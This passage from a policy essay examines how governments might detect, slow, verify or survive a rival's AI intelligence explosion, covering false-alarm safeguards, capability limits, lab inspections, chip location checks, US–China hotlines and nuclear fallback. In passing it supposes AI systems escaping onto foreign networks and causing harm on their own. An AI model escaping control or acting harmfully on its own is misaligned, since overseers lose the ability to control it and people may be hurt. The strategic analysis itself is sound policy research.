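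Other governments have not agreed to that definition. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds little clarity about what states mean by human control. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it.

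A state could let software launch a cyberattack on a rival's data centre without clearly breaking any of these promises. China and Russia have also called for human control over other weapons, but in general terms, without mentioning computer sabotage. Yet an automatic cyberattack could start a war that ends with nuclear weapons, even if people make every nuclear decision.

### What a defensible scheme would need

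Some safeguards greatly reduce the chance of a false alarm. The table continues the example of a trigger with a 2% monthly error rate:

| Arrangement | Chance of a false attack within two years |
|---|---|
| One indicator | 38% |
| Two indicators that must agree, with half of their errors shared | 22% |
| Authority that expires after six months, without renewal | 11% |
| One indicator and a person who stops nine out of ten false alarms | 5% |
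| Two fully independent indicators that must agree | 1% |

Independent confirmation helps most in this example, and a laboratory's internal records and its chip use might be independent enough of each other to provide it. Before adopting a trigger, a government could run it for a year without connecting it to any response and see how often it would have been wrong.

The first steps should be reversible. The government could send more submarines to sea, demand an inspection or suspend chip exports, and reverse any of these if the alarm proved false, as the Atlantic commander could recall his bombers. Advance orders suit such steps because a mistake would do little harm, but bombing a data centre should always require a new decision. A government could also use the trigger just to call its leaders together within a day, which would address the disbelief and hesitation that delayed action on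 Iran for years.

An expiry date makes leaders review an arrangement they might otherwise inherit and forget. Eisenhower's instructions had no publicly known expiry date, and officials renewed their substance even after McNamara had rejected the idea behind them. But the date must not pressure leaders to act early. The three European governments were under pressure to use snapback before it expired because they could not renew it alone. A government that can renew its own delegation whenever it likes has no reason to use it just because it is about to expire.

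Finally, a person must be able to stop the response, with enough time and access to the original evidence to form an independent judgement. An officer who sees only a green or red light can do little more than trust the machine. The veto weakens the threat, because the rival may hope that whoever holds it will lose their nerve, but it is probably still worth having for an attack that could start a nuclear war.

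All this checking takes time. A scheme with proper safeguards could therefore help in the middle case, but in the fast case, with two weeks of usable warning time, a government that kept the safeguards would probably act too late.

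## Ways to gain time, and ways to do without it

A government can gain time by slowing its rival's takeoff, noticing it sooner or deciding faster. The leading state can also try to make its success less frightening to others, and any state can prepare for a takeoff it notices too late.

The table shows how the first three changes would affect the margin in the middle and fast cases described earlier. It assumes that outsiders take twice as long to notice a takeoff that runs at half the speed.

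| Change | Middle case (weeks) | Fast case (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +13 | −6 |
| Takeoff at half the speed | +42 | −4 |
| Detection within two weeks | +21 | −4 |
| Verification and decision within three weeks | +23 | −2.5 |
| All three, with detection still within two weeks | +70 | +5.5 |

No single change is enough in the fast case. Even halving the speed of the takeoff gains only two weeks, because the detection lag doubles too.

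### Limits on capability and speed

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep humanity in charge. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company must show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

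They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average (geometric mean), its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, so a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 8 is 2.1.

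Measuring perplexity can reveal software progress that counting chips would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it was much better than compute alone. More efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement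 learning. A company could, for example, stop the first stage just short of the limit and spend the rest of its compute on the second.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A foreign government could not rely on the companies' own figures. Its inspectors would have to test the raw model on texts the developer had never seen, because the developer could otherwise train the model on them.

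A cap on capability would stop progress only while it lasted. The company could keep buying chips and collecting ideas in the meantime, then advance faster once the cap loosened. A speed limit would instead spread the same progress over a longer period.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He thinks spending even one or two extra years on safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the last workable moment came a year later and detection took no longer, the margin in the middle case would grow from 13 weeks to 65.

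Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with government help, and finally democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

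In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Chinese leaders could object for a similar reason. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, keep export controls on chips and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. His plan would give China more time but still leave the United States ahead.

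A law could slow companies that would not slow down voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the middle case, the last workable moment comes nine months after the explosion begins, so Congress would have to pass such a law well before anyone detected an explosion.

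American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Slowing both countries requires an agreement, and in Gan's model, the later a follower starts cheating during a pause, the faster it catches up. The two governments would therefore need inspections that catch cheating quickly, and they would have to keep improving them throughout the pause.

### Inspectors, chip checks and internal models

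Inspections have a precedent in arms control. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, checking what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could look for banned missiles without learning everything about how the other built the permitted ones.

An AI laboratory is harder to monitor from its gate, because a finished model can be sent out over a network and an AI can help build its successor without leaving the laboratory. Inspectors would need to see which jobs were running, how much compute each one used and whether people still chose the experiments. That access would also reveal much of what the laboratory wanted to keep secret.

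Location checks on chips reveal less, because they show roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If nobody has extracted the key, the chip is within that distance too. Such checks could expose smuggling or a hidden data centre, but a country that makes its own chips could leave out the key.

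In the CNAS report, Stokes proposes tracking performance thresholds as well as inputs, which would help detect software progress that leaves no physical sign. A government could set a threshold for how much of a research project an AI can complete alone, and start an inquiry when a model crossed it. But if the government tested only public models, it might learn months late that an internal model had crossed the threshold.

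Developers could instead report on their internal models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An advance on the first day of a quarter could therefore go unreported for 13 weeks, which is the whole margin in the middle case. Requiring developers to report within days of a specified event would be more useful. Neither rule would inform a foreign government unless someone shared the reports with it.

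Embedded evaluators could notice a change within days. Amodei wants them to have ongoing access like that of employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. METR's earlier assessment shows that evaluators might still disagree about what they saw, and that a company might not let them publish the most informative part.

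### Secrets that protect and secrets that frighten

Greater transparency could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In the earlier model, a state that had to be 46% sure of an explosion before attacking would wait if it were only 40% sure. An honest report that the explosion had begun would remove its doubt and could lead it to attack.

Companies already face a commercial version of this problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that publishing the company's scores lets competitors see more clearly where it stands. He decided the need for shared safety measures mattered more. A government might decide differently if a nuclear-armed rival could learn from the scores that it was falling behind.

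Regular reporting would be safest if it started before anyone had a large lead. Rivals could then follow each step and negotiate along the way, and a developer under false suspicion could clear itself. If the first report arrived in the middle of an intelligence explosion, it would come as a large shock and leave rivals little time to respond.

Better security makes theft harder, but it has the opposite drawback of shutting out the spies who could tell a rival that nothing alarming is happening. By the earlier estimates, a state that loses its source inside a laboratory may need three months to a year to notice an explosion, instead of a few weeks. Weak security at American laboratories may therefore make China less fearful, since China can see what they are doing and perhaps steal enough to keep up. But the same weaknesses could let terrorists or criminals steal the models.

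A compromise would be to guard the weights and methods closely while disclosing a few agreed facts, such as how much research is fully automated. Facts that reassure a rival without helping it are hard to find, as Anthropic's redactions show. China would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. Joint teams might be more credible, but each government would expect the other's inspectors to spy.

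### Faster decisions and a line to Beijing

A standing group of technical experts could shorten verification. They would need security clearances and experience inside AI laboratories before a crisis, because recruiting them once it had begun could take up much of the government's warning time. Former embedded evaluators would be obvious candidates. Ministers could use exercises to learn which evidence they would dispute and which options the armed forces could not carry out.

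A government that prepares to act faster can also make mistakes faster, and its rival may see the preparations as a threat. The government could reduce the first risk by using the time it saves to check the evidence. If exercises cut the time needed to decide in the middle case from eight weeks to one, it could spend the other seven looking for a second source without acting any later than before.

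A call to the rival could settle some questions sooner. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

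The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But the wording could cause confusion if they ever had to agree on what counts as superintelligence in the usual sense.

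Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

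An incident channel is better suited to accidents than to a race. A government whose AI has escaped onto foreign networks has good reason to warn others, but one that has just automated its AI research may prefer to keep quiet. The channel could still help establish whether a cyberattack was deliberate, which players disagreed about in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, served a similar purpose. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain that their aircraft were flying to a damaged American ship and not joining the war. But a hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

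### Convincing a rival that it would survive

A state has less reason to attack if it expects to survive losing the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). The United States could provide believable evidence of its intentions, or it could change its own incentives and options so that trampling became unattractive or impossible.

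A public promise is one way to change incentives, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation at home and abroad. A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further by making trampling very difficult or impossible. Other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware mechanisms to keep AIs from having certain capabilities. An adversary would still need to check that the US military was using the restricted models and had no others.

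Patell and Guest distinguish two forms of the commitment problem that these measures face. The *power shift problem* is that penalties lose their force as the state grows stronger. If the United States had to forfeit a trillion-dollar deposit for breaking its word, the loss would be serious now but perhaps trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. An aggressive government could also behave well until it was strong enough to break its word. The *type shift problem* is that a sincere government may change its mind, or voters may replace it.

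The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 illustrates both the method and its weakness. The United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences, so each could expect its nuclear missiles to get through. The treaty lasted 30 years and remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. Then a later American president, who wanted missile defences, gave the required six months' notice and withdrew from it. Six months would be enough for the 16-week response in the middle case, but only if the United States gave notice before it used its new power.

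Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably fail if an adversary was sure both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample the adversary. Real adversaries would be less certain, so partial reassurance might be enough. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would only have to last until then.

The earlier attack model can be used to estimate how much partial reassurance could achieve. Suppose China would lose 20 if the United States trampled it, and thinks there is a 60% chance that an American superintelligence would make that possible. China would lose 3 by attacking, and the attack would have a 50% chance of working. If China waited until it was certain, it would have a 50% chance of still being able to act.

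| Chance that the United States would use the advantage to trample China | Expected loss for China if American AI succeeds | How sure of an explosion China must be to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | 77% |
| 40% | 4.8 | It should not attack even if certain |

In the second row, an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 2.4, which is less than China would lose by attacking. China still thinks the United States is quite likely to trample it if given the chance, but no longer likely enough to justify an attack.

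One objection is that companies build the AI, while most of these measures would bind the government. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy or take over the companies' most important systems, and that rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the government anyway. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Patell and Guest also answer critics who dislike making concessions to adversaries, arguing that the United States would benefit too, because even a war it expected to win would do it extreme harm.

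### Riding it out

Some proposals would prepare a state for an explosion that it did not notice in time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. A government prepared this way would not need to know exactly when its rival's explosion began.

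Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a related strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch AI progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resilient, for example by protecting power grids and practising how to operate when systems fail.

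Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, but MAIM would rely on a constant threat to strike first. He therefore wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer that rivals remain able to sabotage one another.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports hardening. Protecting missile submarines keeps a state able to retaliate without making its arsenal more powerful each month, whereas a hardened data centre can keep improving the AI that rivals fear. Rivals may attack before the data centre is finished, because afterwards they could no longer stop the programme by force.

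Israel faced such a deadline in 2012. Its defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear programme was approaching a "zone of immunity" as Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain at Fordow, where Israeli bombs could not reach them. Israel didn't attack that year, so such a deadline does not always lead to war. One reason was that the United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer. A state that feared an American or Chinese AI programme might have no stronger ally to rely on.

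Hardening might be less provocative if both states did it at the same pace, or before either was close to automating its research. But neither can be sure how close the other is, and a rival could mistake early construction for preparation to race.

Mazarr is less worried about a sudden loss because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He expects a series of smaller emergencies, such as cyberattacks or AI systems that cause harm on their own. The Hugging Face hack later in 2026 fits that forecast. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed fits it less well, though a doubling is far from the sudden leap that Mazarr doubts. If he is wrong about the pace, a state that had promised not to attack would have given up one of its few ways to stop a rival.

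### Copying the leader

A state that comes second could also try to catch up quickly. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. A follower that could not steal the weights could train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, if the leader let outsiders use it.

This approach, often called *fast-following*, can give a state much more time than an attack would. Suppose the leader puts its programme beyond reach after 39 weeks but becomes able to disarm a nuclear power only after three years. A rival that notices the explosion in week 30 has nine weeks left to attack successfully, but 126 weeks to copy the AI and use it to strengthen its defences.

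A stolen copy of the leader's model would become outdated quickly during an intelligence explosion. If AI were improving at eight times the old pace, a model stolen six weeks earlier would already be behind by almost a year's progress at the old pace. The leader could also use its better AI to prevent theft.

China may already be better prepared to follow than to lead. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking find that experts there care as much about applying AI widely as about having the best model, and do not think a decisive moment is approaching. Export controls make following harder, because a stolen model is of little use without enough chips. They help preserve the American lead, but they could also leave Chinese leaders with fewer alternatives to an attack.

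### Nuclear forces as a fallback

Secure nuclear forces would protect a state even if it detected the intelligence explosion late, could not copy the AI and distrusted its rival's promises. The state can send more submarines to sea immediately, but new submarines and warheads take years to build, so it has to start building them before it has evidence of an intelligence explosion. The leader in AI could help by promising not to build the sensors and interceptors that would make those forces useless, although this promise would raise the same doubts as any other promise of restraint.

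The main objection is that rivals can see a state's insurance as preparation for war. If it builds a larger arsenal, they may build more weapons or put their existing ones on higher alert. A larger arsenal also would not help much against gradual economic or political domination.

Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on an ally's arsenal or on the leader's restraint. If they trusted neither, some might try to build their own bomb and would risk a preventive attack before it was ready.
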